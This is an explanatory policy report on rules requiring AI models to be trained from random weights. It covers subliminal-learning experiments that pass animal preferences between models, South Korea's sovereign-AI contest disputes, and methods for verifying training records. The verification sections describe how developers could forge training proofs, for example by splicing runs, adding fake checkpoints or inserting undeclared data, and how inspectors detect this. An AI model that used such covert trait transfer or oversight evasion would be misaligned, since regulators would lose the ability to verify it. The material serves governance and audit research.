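Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used two families of small open models, Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with about a billion. In each family, they found or trained pairs of teacher and student models that shared their initial weights, their training data, both or neither. They gave the teacher a preference for an animal, had it write numbers, and trained the student on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

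The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did, and how large the typical increase was in those cases.

| Model family | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
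| Pythia | Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training data, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest within the same model, but it never disappeared. Even for Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 students beat every control, when chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. In Pythia, sharing only the initial weights helped much more than sharing only the data order. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights helped no more than sharing neither. Having the same finished base model seems to matter most, and a fresh start removes this link between models that would otherwise inherit the same weights.

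Tang and colleagues also found a partial explanation for transfer between separate models. They replaced the teacher's sequences with randomly ordered numbers, keeping each number as frequent as it had been in the originals. Within the same model, this preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Some of the signal therefore lies in how often the teacher produces each number, and a student could learn that association without sharing the teacher's weights.

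Fresh weights gave even less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The preference passed to the student in every condition Tang and colleagues tried, and teachers from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage. In a wider test with larger models, it passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student's training text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities contained information about it. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, the effect fell sharply.

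Under a from-scratch rule, starting from random weights makes a new model less likely to inherit traits through an old model's outputs, but doesn't rule it out, and may help very little if the developer distils from the old model's probabilities. Removing suspicious words from the old model's text isn't enough either. To be sure that a new model has inherited nothing from a distrusted one, a developer has to exclude the old model's outputs as well as its weights.

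The study doesn't test the case that such a rule would create, in which a student learns from a teacher during its own pre-training. All the students had already had some pre-training before they began learning from a teacher. A Pythia model that had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps picked up almost nothing from the probabilities of well-trained teachers, while one that had completed 4,000 could already acquire the preference. Learning from a teacher at the very start of pre-training might therefore have little effect, but that protection would last for only a small part of the run.

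The study also doesn't show that dangerous traits pass between unrelated models. It covers preferences for animals, and to a lesser extent trees and colours, mostly in very small models. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models appeared only after so much training on numbers that the student's language had begun to deteriorate. The experiments don't show whether a tendency to deceive is harder or easier to pass on than a preference for bears.

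## South Korea's from-scratch requirement

South Korea's government has applied a from-scratch requirement to large language models, although its aim was national independence, not safety. In January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT excluded Naver Cloud, one of the favourites in a contest for state support, because parts of its model used weights from a Chinese model. The ministry never made clear whether retraining those weights would have been enough to meet the requirement. The requirement seems to let companies build on their own earlier weights, which a safety rule would need to prevent.

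### The contest and its test

The ministry opened the contest in June 2025 to reduce the country's reliance on foreign AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, entrants had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. In August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to evaluate them roughly every six months and eliminate one each time until two remained.

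The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put the teams' combined support at 200 billion won, about $150 million. Much of this was computing power. Kan and colleagues report that the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. Each team also received about $2 million to buy data of its own. The government offered each team about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

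The ministry wanted "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training" and ruled out models made by fine-tuning a foreign one, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean news site that quotes the project notice. The call for entries also required that the model raise no licensing issues with other companies' models, according to Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은*.

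This definition clearly excludes a fine-tuned foreign language model. It is less clear whether it excludes a model when the team pre-trains the main network itself but borrows a smaller part. The ministry gave a more exact test only after the teams had presented their models on 30 December. In early January, KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry had clarified that it judged originality by technical evidence, such as random initial weights and complete training records, and that any reuse of pre-trained weights would disqualify a model. When the ministry announced the first results on 15 January, it described initialising the weights and then training them as the minimum condition for independence. Teams could still use open-source designs and code.

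The ministry also had a policy test, under which a team had to be able to keep developing and running its model in any situation, free of licence restrictions and outside control. Under the ethical test, a team had to comply with licences and credit the work it had drawn on.

### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters and found a similarity of 96.8%. DigitalToday reported that Sionic AI had applied unsuccessfully to the contest.

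LayerNorm (layer normalisation) keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, then multiplies each by a learned weight. Ko compared these learned weights. Unlike most weights, they normally start at exactly 1 in every model, and training often moves them only a little. Any two models would therefore have a similarity of 100% in these weights before training, and models that different companies have trained separately can still look much alike afterwards.

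Ko used cosine similarity, which for two lists of weights, a and b, is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose one model has the weights 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and another has 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The products add up to 4.00 and each length is √4.16, so the similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or 96%. Yet the two patterns are unrelated, because a weight above 1 in one model is equally likely to be above or below 1 in the other. The score is high because both lists average 1. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and for these two lists it is exactly 0.

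Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made essentially this argument in Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. He called the similarity a statistical illusion and said the models' patterns did not match when Upstage used Pearson correlation. Lim Sung-bin, a professor of statistics at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone cannot establish copying.

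Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights were only about 0.0004% of Solar Open, or around 400,000 out of 100 billion. That is a good reason not to judge the whole model by them. But DigitalToday reports that he also claimed the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. This doesn't follow, because comparing the LayerNorm weights doesn't test the rest.

The training history was better evidence. The day after the accusation, Upstage invited about 70 people from industry and government to a public session, which around 2,000 others watched live online. Kim showed logs and checkpoints from three months of training. The loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose. Training that continued from GLM-4.5-Air's weights would normally have started with a much lower loss.

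Kim also compared the models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. About 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar Open's vocabulary (41%) also appeared in the other model's vocabulary of about 150,000. He said tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The low overlap is weaker evidence that the weights were new, because a developer can fit a new tokenizer to an old network and keep most of what the network has learned.

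Ko apologised on 3 January. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he said he had raised the matter quickly, before further checks, because the model was of national importance. He had already conceded that similar designs and training code could explain a similarity he had found in another part of the models, but at that point he still believed Upstage had used most of Zhipu's training code without saying so. Kim replied that nobody could have reused that code because large developers don't publish it. Upstage had used parts of a public codebase for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice.

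The contest's reviewers then examined the technical reports and training logs of all five teams. The ministry concluded that every team except Naver Cloud had designed its model and trained the weights itself. Reviewers criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their sources, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not decide whether they passed.

### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoders

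Naver Cloud's case was easier to establish because the company had disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an open model, which came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Naver scored among the top four teams, so under the original plan only NC AI, which came last, would have left the contest, but the ministry eliminated both companies.

Naver argued that it had built the core of its model entirely with its own technology. It said it had chosen a proven external encoder for compatibility and efficiency, and compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which turns what the eye sees into signals for the brain. Naver also had its own vision technology, VUClip. According to DigitalToday, Naver described a different model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni, as its main model for the project. However, Weekly Kyunghyang reported that Naver submitted HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B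 Think, the model with the Qwen encoder, and that the ministry rejected it.

At a briefing on 15 January, ministry officials answering questions about the decision said Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand, according to a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). After the controversy began, Naver explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the model, but the ministry said this came too late to affect the result.

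The ministry had a good case on the technical question. Naver may well have been able to replace the encoders, as it claimed, but the reviewers had to judge the model it had submitted. The ministry's handling of the rules is harder to defend. Kan and colleagues report that it had been unclear about what teams could take from open-source models, and that it decided only after the submissions that even auxiliary components needed new weights. In effect, the ministry applied the requirement to the whole model after Naver had applied it only to the main network.

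South Korean experts disagreed about whether the test was the right one. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought the decision predictable, since the government wanted models for critical infrastructure that would not depend on foreign technology. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued in DigitalToday that a country needs the right and ability to modify and run a model, and can have both without training one from scratch. His argument is strong if independence is the only aim, because a foreign developer cannot take back weights that a country has downloaded under a permanent and unrestricted licence. But the country might still worry about hidden faults in weights that somebody else has trained, which a licence does not fix.

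Lee Seung-hyun, vice-president of the AI company 42Maru, gave a less convincing reason for the ministry's test. He said developers can explain and manage the answers of a model they have trained from scratch. Complete training records help developers trace which data a model has seen, but don't show how its billions of weights produce a particular answer.

### Would retrained foreign weights have passed?

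The officials gave two different reasons for excluding Naver. They said that, as a general principle, a team must initialise the weights and then train them. But when a reporter asked whether the contest prohibited all external encoders, they replied that using them is common in development, and that the problem was that Naver had kept the weights frozen instead of updating them. Jung Haedong, who manages AI programmes at a government research-funding institute, gave a similar answer in a report by Asia Business Daily.

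These reasons lead to different results for a team that continues to train a foreign encoder:

| How the team uses a foreign encoder | If the weights must start afresh | If the weights only need further training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trained weights unchanged | Fails | Fails |
| Continues training the weights | Fails | Passes |
| Copies the design and trains new weights | Passes | Passes |

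The ministry probably meant to require that training start from newly initialised weights, as it said in its formal explanation. DigitalToday later summarised the rule as excluding external encoder weights that a team had frozen "without resetting them". A test of only whether the weights had changed would also be easy to get around, since a single training step would change them.

Another of the officials' answers suggests otherwise. They said that teams should not free-ride on somebody else's training experience, and promised "differentiated scoring depending on the degree of direct training". If every component must start from new weights, it is unclear what a partial degree of direct training would be. The officials may have meant partly retrained components, or they may have wanted to reward teams that also used their own designs and data.

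The facts of Naver's case are slightly uncertain, because DigitalToday described the weights as "fine-tuned" while the officials called them frozen. Both could be true if Alibaba had fine-tuned the encoder and Naver then left it unchanged. If Naver did the fine-tuning, the officials' description was wrong, and the exclusion could be justified only on the grounds that Naver hadn't trained the encoder from scratch. Retrained foreign weights would therefore probably have failed, but the ministry doesn't seem to have ruled on such a case.

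The ministry's tests also do not clearly forbid distillation, in which a team trains its model on text generated by a foreign model, if the licence permits it. The tests cover a model's weights, its design and whether the team secured its own data and rights.

### The search for clearer criteria

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge of the contest, promised more specific criteria for from-scratch training and the use of open source. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the project had started without a complete set of rules. The ministry had adjusted its criteria along the way in consultation with the companies.

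With only three teams left, the ministry invited applications for a fourth place from 23 January to 12 February. It said it would strengthen the checks on independence but give details later. Naver, NC AI, Kakao, KT and other well-known candidates stayed out. In ZDNet Korea's *독파모 추가 공모 나선 정부, 기업 반응은?*, people in the industry listed the unclear standard, the late start and the damage to a company's reputation if it lost among the reasons.

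Only two startups applied, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, and the ministry chose Motif. Trillion Labs had offered to publish checkpoints of its model when it was 10% trained, 20% trained and so on, so that anyone could download them and follow its development. This would have given outsiders much more to check than a presentation after the event.

In June 2026, Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry was still clarifying its guidelines. Another of its articles, *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, reports that the government issued guidelines after the copying allegations. It also describes a continuing argument over whether an independent model needs an original architecture as well as fresh weights. Opponents thought requiring an original architecture was unrealistic for latecomers, given how many proven open designs already exist.

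By the August evaluation, the ministry and the teams had agreed on criteria, and reviewers checked minimum standards of technical, policy and ethical independence, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). That sounds like another pass-or-fail test. The ministry also raised one part of the expert score from 10 to 15 points, but Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, described that part as usability, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026). The promised scale for degrees of direct training doesn't appear in the main scoring categories the ministry announced, so it's unclear whether it was used.

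### Motif's elimination and the final round

The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August, although Motif led the global benchmark with 11.9 points out of 25, against an average of 9.48. The ministry published the full scores nine days later. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives 70.6 points out of 100 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

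In Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), Ryu praises Motif's original algorithms and model design but says the company did less well on usability, which now carried more weight. A from-scratch model was enough to stay eligible but not to win. Motif appealed, but the agency running the contest dismissed the appeal in September, apparently without giving reasons.

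The three remaining teams are in the last round, and the ministry expects to choose two in February 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that the government also plans to spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on a separate, larger programme to build frontier models, starting in March. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Ryu explains that the gap to the leading models had widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. It isn't yet clear whether the new programme will require training from scratch.

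LG's November release of K-EXAONE 2.5 is especially relevant to a safety rule because LG made the model in eight weeks by further training K-EXAONE 2.0, its model from the second round. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that LG's own tests showed an improvement of more than 70% across 24 benchmarks. LG describes the model as a way to try out techniques for its final entry. It may not build that entry from the same weights, so the release doesn't prove that the contest allows doing so.

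The ministry's stated aims suggest that it would let a company build on its own earlier models. The project notice excludes models derived from foreign ones, and the policy test is whether a team can keep improving its own model. A company that trains one model from scratch and extends it for years would satisfy both, but under a safety rule it would be the main concern. Read literally, the ministry's demand for initialised weights would apply to each new model, but there is no sign that the ministry meant to stop South Korean companies from building on their own work.

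### How much carries over to a safety rule

The ministry had advantages that a safety regulator would lack. The teams wanted its money and chips, so they had reason to hand over technical reports and logs. Ko could make his comparison because the weights of both models were public. If a frontier developer kept its weights and training methods secret, a rival could not make a similar comparison, and the developer might also resist an official request.

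The penalty was also mild. Naver lost its place in the contest but kept its model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Naver's consortium won another state-backed project in September, beating one led by SK Telecom. A safety regulator would have to stop a company from using or selling a model that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the company would have far more reason than Naver did to conceal what it had done or to challenge an unclear definition in court.

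The contest also cannot show whether training from scratch slows the growth of AI capabilities, because it set no compute limit, rewarded better performance, and involved models well below the frontier. On 2 December 2026, leading South Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. These scores exclude Motif, whose August score used an older version of the index.

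A safety law would face the same drafting problems, and they would be more expensive at the frontier. If the ministry's original call had named auxiliary components, Naver could probably have avoided exclusion by training its own encoders. A safety law would also need to name them, state whether further training can ever make inherited weights acceptable, and apply the same answer to a company's own earlier models. Developers would need these rules before pre-training, because a company that learned afterwards that its starting weights were illegal would have to repeat the whole run.

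## Checking that training began from random weights

An inspector who enforces a from-scratch rule has to check that the declared starting weights were random and that the finished model came from them. The first check is fairly easy, especially if the developer has to generate the weights by a fixed procedure. The second is harder because the inspector has to check months of training without repeating all of it.

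Researchers have tested ways of checking that training began from random weights on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. Even with a perfect record of one training run, an inspector could not learn from it what the developer trains elsewhere.

### Recording and re-running a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. They had ownership disputes in mind. A thief who copies a finished model gets its weights but not the history of how they developed, so the developer can use that history as proof. The method has five steps:

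1. The developer saves the starting weights and names the recipe that generated them.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each update, along with settings such as the learning rate. The log also contains a hash of the examples, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. The developer encrypts the record for the inspector, signs it and publishes a timestamp, which prevents later changes.
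4. The inspector tests whether the starting weights fit the recipe. If the run started from an existing model, the inspector asks for that model's own proof.
5. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the stretches with the largest moves, and compares the results with the saved weights.

Repeating a training run never produces exactly the same weights, because chips and low-level software introduce tiny random differences. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. After one update, the largest discrepancy was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. After all of training was repeated with the same starting weights and data order, the discrepancy was about 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. An inspector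 therefore has to repeat short stretches of training and check that the weights match within a tolerance, rather than repeat the whole run and compare the final weights.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a policy proposal, uses the method for a purpose close to that of a from-scratch rule. It describes a public trust that would supply training data. To confirm that a developer had not first trained the model on a private dataset, the trust would ask for a proof-of-learning and check the starting weights.

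A from-scratch rule makes step 4 simpler because there is only one proof to check. Jia and colleagues allow a model to inherit weights if its parent has a valid proof. This can create a chain of proofs, and the chance that all of them pass falls with each generation. If an honest proof passes 99% of the time, all the proofs in a chain of ten pass only about 90% of the time.

### The test on the starting weights

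Jia and colleagues check the starting weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to judge whether a set of numbers came from a particular distribution. For any value x, the inspector calculates what share of a layer's weights lie below x and what share the declared recipe predicts. The test uses the largest difference:

D = largest gap, over all x, between the observed share and the predicted share

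Some gap always appears by chance, but it shrinks as the number of weights grows. With n weights, a truly random start produces a gap above about 1.63 ÷ √n only 1% of the time.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights and the recipe specifies a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 1% limit is then 0.0163. If training has raised the standard deviation to 0.022, the expected gap is about 0.023, which exceeds the limit. With 100 million weights, the limit falls to 0.00016, and a change in standard deviation of less than 0.1% would be enough to exceed it. The test may be too sensitive at that size, since rounding the starting weights to a coarse 16-bit format could make truly random weights fail.

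The test detected ordinary training almost at once. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, at least one layer fell below the 1% level after an average of 7 updates, out of 78,000 in the full run. By then, the network's accuracy was 10.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. For the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, one update was enough.

An inspector who rejects a network when any one layer fails would need a stricter limit than 1% for each layer. At 1%, a 50-layer network that did start from random weights would be rejected about 40% of the time. Dividing the limit by the number of layers, a standard correction, brings the false alarm rate for the whole network back to about 1%.

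A more serious weakness is that the test measures only how often each value occurs, not which connection has which value. Weights can have exactly the right spread of values and still carry information in their arrangement. The test is good at catching a developer who passes off an ordinary trained model as random weights, but much less reliable against one who has tried to disguise the trained model.

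### Why a random first checkpoint is not enough

Anyone can generate random weights in a few minutes. A developer who has continued training an old model could save a file of random numbers, label it the first checkpoint and submit it with the finished model. The file would pass the test for randomness because it is random, but the finished model would not have been trained from it.

A developer could make a better forgery by joining two genuine records. It would train a new model from random weights for a short time, then switch to the old model and record its further training. Every update would be real except the switch. Jia and colleagues tried this and found that the switch moved the weights about as far as the distance between two unrelated models, much further than real updates did, so they re-run the largest updates first. In their set-up, an inspector who checked the same number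 of updates at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the switch.

Later papers showed that people could forge these proofs in other ways. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that this is possible because the method lets a developer choose starting weights that look random but make forgery easier, and design or reorder the training data so that the updates lead to the weights the developer wants.

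The original method also assumed a weaker opponent. Jia and colleagues wanted forging a proof to take at least as much compute as training the model, which is enough to deter a thief. But a frontier developer might be willing to use that much compute to keep using a valuable old model. Choi and colleagues therefore aim for a proof that no one could forge with a feasible amount of compute, though they don't claim to have achieved it.

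### Deriving the starting weights from a seed

Choi and colleagues take away the developer's choice of starting weights. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a generator that turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In their scheme, which they call proof-of-training-data, the developer has to calculate the seed from the training data:

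seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of any document changes both completely.

The inspector can repeat the calculation from the hashes and compare the result with the first checkpoint. This is a much stronger check than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because the weights have to match the calculated values rather than just look random. The developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of r, which allows several experiments on the same data, but has no practical way to make the starting weights resemble those of an existing model.

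A regulator could also issue the seed when the developer registers a run. The developer then could not choose the seed, and the record could not predate the registration. Zhao and colleagues' fixed pattern of zeros and ones would be just as easy to verify.

Either approach settles where the declared run began. The inspector still has to establish that the developer really trained from there.

### Following the run from checkpoint to checkpoint

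Re-running every stretch of training would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper check that an inspector can apply to all of them. A language model briefly remembers the text it has just seen, so its loss on that text is lower than on similar text it has never seen:

memorisation of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

If the log lists a document as training data between checkpoints 6 and 7, the model's memorisation of it should jump at checkpoint 7 and then slowly fade. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this pattern. The inspector needs to test only a sample of the documents. With a 1% sample, the new checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-runs.

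Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

| What the developer does | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of text from before the jump |
| Inserts artificial checkpoints to smooth out the jump | The jump disappears, but so does the normal pattern of memorisation |
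| Trains on extra data without declaring it | Re-running the affected stretch; the memorisation test misses it |
| Skips some of the declared data | Weaker memorisation than expected, which a re-run can confirm |

The third kind is the hardest to find. If the developer spreads the extra data over most of the run, re-running a few randomly chosen stretches will probably find some of it. If the developer puts a lot of it in one place, the weights move unusually far during that part of the run. A modest amount of extra data in a few places can escape both checks.

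This gap matters less for a from-scratch rule than for rules about data. Adding a few stolen books or a backdoor might take very little training, but inheriting a frontier model brings in a huge amount of training at once, which should leave a much larger trace. However, Choi and colleagues' list of attacks is not complete, and they warn that a developer might combine several methods of cheating or misreport the learning rate to hide a large change.

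Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. The model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't derive a seed from that data beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same limitation. An inspector could verify the pre-training and check that reinforcement learning started from exactly the resulting base model, but would have weaker evidence about what followed. As post-training takes a larger share of compute, the share of the run that this method covers well shrinks.

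### Signed records and cryptographic proofs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Saving all the weights each time would take far too much space, so the software stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the data and of the optimiser's running averages. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next. The software signs each entry and repeats a random 1% of the updates while training continues, so the inspector can check the finished record on an ordinary processor.

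For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Repeating 1% of the updates was almost always enough to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found could poison a model.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to make research results more trustworthy, and it fits a from-scratch rule less well. The inspector must already have the true starting weights, so the system needs something like Choi and colleagues' seed. The random repeats also work best against cheating that affects many updates. If each false update has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance that none of 500 is repeated is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a developer needs only one false update to swap in an old model. If the swap happens inside a recorded update, the inspector seems to have only a 1% chance of repeating it, and so would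 also need to look for unusually large changes, as Jia and colleagues do.

The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computers to sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter this program. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a company or government protecting a frontier model would have far more reason to break the program, and more skilled people to try.

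Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this assumption. They let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update of a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. But the proofs are slow to produce. According to Liu and Sharma, one such system takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time rose in proportion to size, each update of a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day to prove. Liu and Sharma say these methods are usually too slow to be practical, though they also cite a 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

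Some systems with similar names need less computation but don't prove that training began from random weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a "proof of training" shows that a secret set of weights reaches a claimed score on text the auditor has chosen. The proof doesn't cover the training run, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the run's length, and a model that started from inherited weights could pass as easily as one trained from scratch.

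### Comparing two finished models

An inspector without a training record can still test whether one model descends from another. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare two models' weights to test whether they could have come from separate random starts.

The test works because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If a developer renumbers them and moves their connections accordingly, the network works exactly as before. Neuron 17 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in an unrelated model than any other neuron in the same layer. But if the second model started from the first one's weights, the two neurons usually do resemble each other, even after long further training. The test pairs each neuron in one model with its closest match in the other, then measures how well their numbers agree. From this it calculates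 a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least as well by chance.

This baseline is what the first comparison in the Upstage dispute lacked.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B. Their main tests identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Nobody seems to have tested a model whose later training was several times longer than its original training, as could happen after repeated yearly updates.

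An inspector who treats p-values below 1% as proof of copying will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated model pairs. The related pairs had p-values so close to zero that the inspector could use a far stricter cut-off without missing any of them.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the neurons after training, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test, which compares two sets of weights that any such shuffle must rearrange in the same way. This test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still found the connection between two models when Zhu and colleagues replaced individual blocks in one of them with newly trained blocks.

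The second test has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate. It behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs, but that is too few to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four points. The p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. One low value in four is not surprising, but a regulator using a 5% cut-off would have accused an innocent developer on the basis of the 0.03 result.

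Every version of the test needs both models' weights. A regulator could compare a new model with published models and with any earlier ones that the developer hands over. If the developer continued training a model that nobody else knows about, the regulator would have nothing to compare the new model with. The tests also treat a distilled student that started from random weights as independent of its teacher, which is correct under a weights-only rule but makes the tests useless for enforcing a clean-data rule.

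*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test that needs nothing from the suspected copy but its outputs. The test looks for traces of the order in which the possible parent model was trained on its data. A company could use it on a rival's closed model, but would have to know the parent's training data and have either a lot of text from the suspected copy or several newly trained models for comparison. The test can't identify an unknown parent.

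Ancestry tests may be more useful for confirming a declared relationship. Suppose an inspector has monitored a run from random weights to the end of pre-training. Comparing that run's base model with the released model would show whether the release descends from it, even after reinforcement learning that the inspector could not monitor. The comparison would expose a developer who trained a decoy from scratch and released an unrelated old model. It would not rule out that the developer had mixed some of the old model's weights into the new one.

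### Storage, re-runs and secrets at the frontier

Storage would probably be the easiest requirement to meet. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters in 100,000 updates and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. In a common set-up, each checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes, including the optimiser's averages, which the inspector needs for a re-run. The hundred checkpoints take 1.4 petabytes, and storing them costs very little compared with the training run. Saving every update in full would take a thousand times as much space.

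Re-running is more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Choi and colleagues' new checks, at 1.3% of that, would cost about $6.4 million, and each of the hundred stretches would cost another $4.9 million to repeat. A regulator could afford this, but would also need the chips. If the original run took 90 days, an inspector with one-hundredth as many chips would need 90 days to repeat a single stretch.

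To reduce this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick a stretch of training and the developer repeat it, saving checkpoints more often. The inspector then picks a shorter stretch from the new record, and they repeat the process until the stretch is short enough for the inspector to check independently. This helps only if the inspector has suitable hardware, which might be impossible to buy if the developer designs its own chips.

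All of this would take much less computation under a low compute limit. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, repeating one per cent of a run would take 16 H100s about a week.

Secrecy may be a harder problem than cost. To repeat part of a run, the inspector needs the training data, the code and the weights, which are a frontier company's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat the work and report only whether the declaration was correct. But anyone who broke into it could steal the model. The paper compares this information's sensitivity, in some possible futures, to that of nuclear weapon locations.

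### Which tools are ready

The technical tools for inspecting frontier training are still mostly at the research stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof-of-learning and proof-of-training as "requires R&D". It gives the same rating to a processor that would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chips and record what they do. Such a processor would suit a from-scratch rule well because it could record the weights that the chips load when a run begins, without relying on the developer's own logs.

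In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from existing research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six ways for governments to check each other's large AI projects. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They expect that states could get around all three until there is substantial further research. The unsolved problems they list include detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

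Proposals for international agreements already depend on some of these tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four include cryptographic proof of training, three include re-running declared work, and seven include on-site inspectors. Inspectors could at least watch a run begin and keep a copy of its starting weights.

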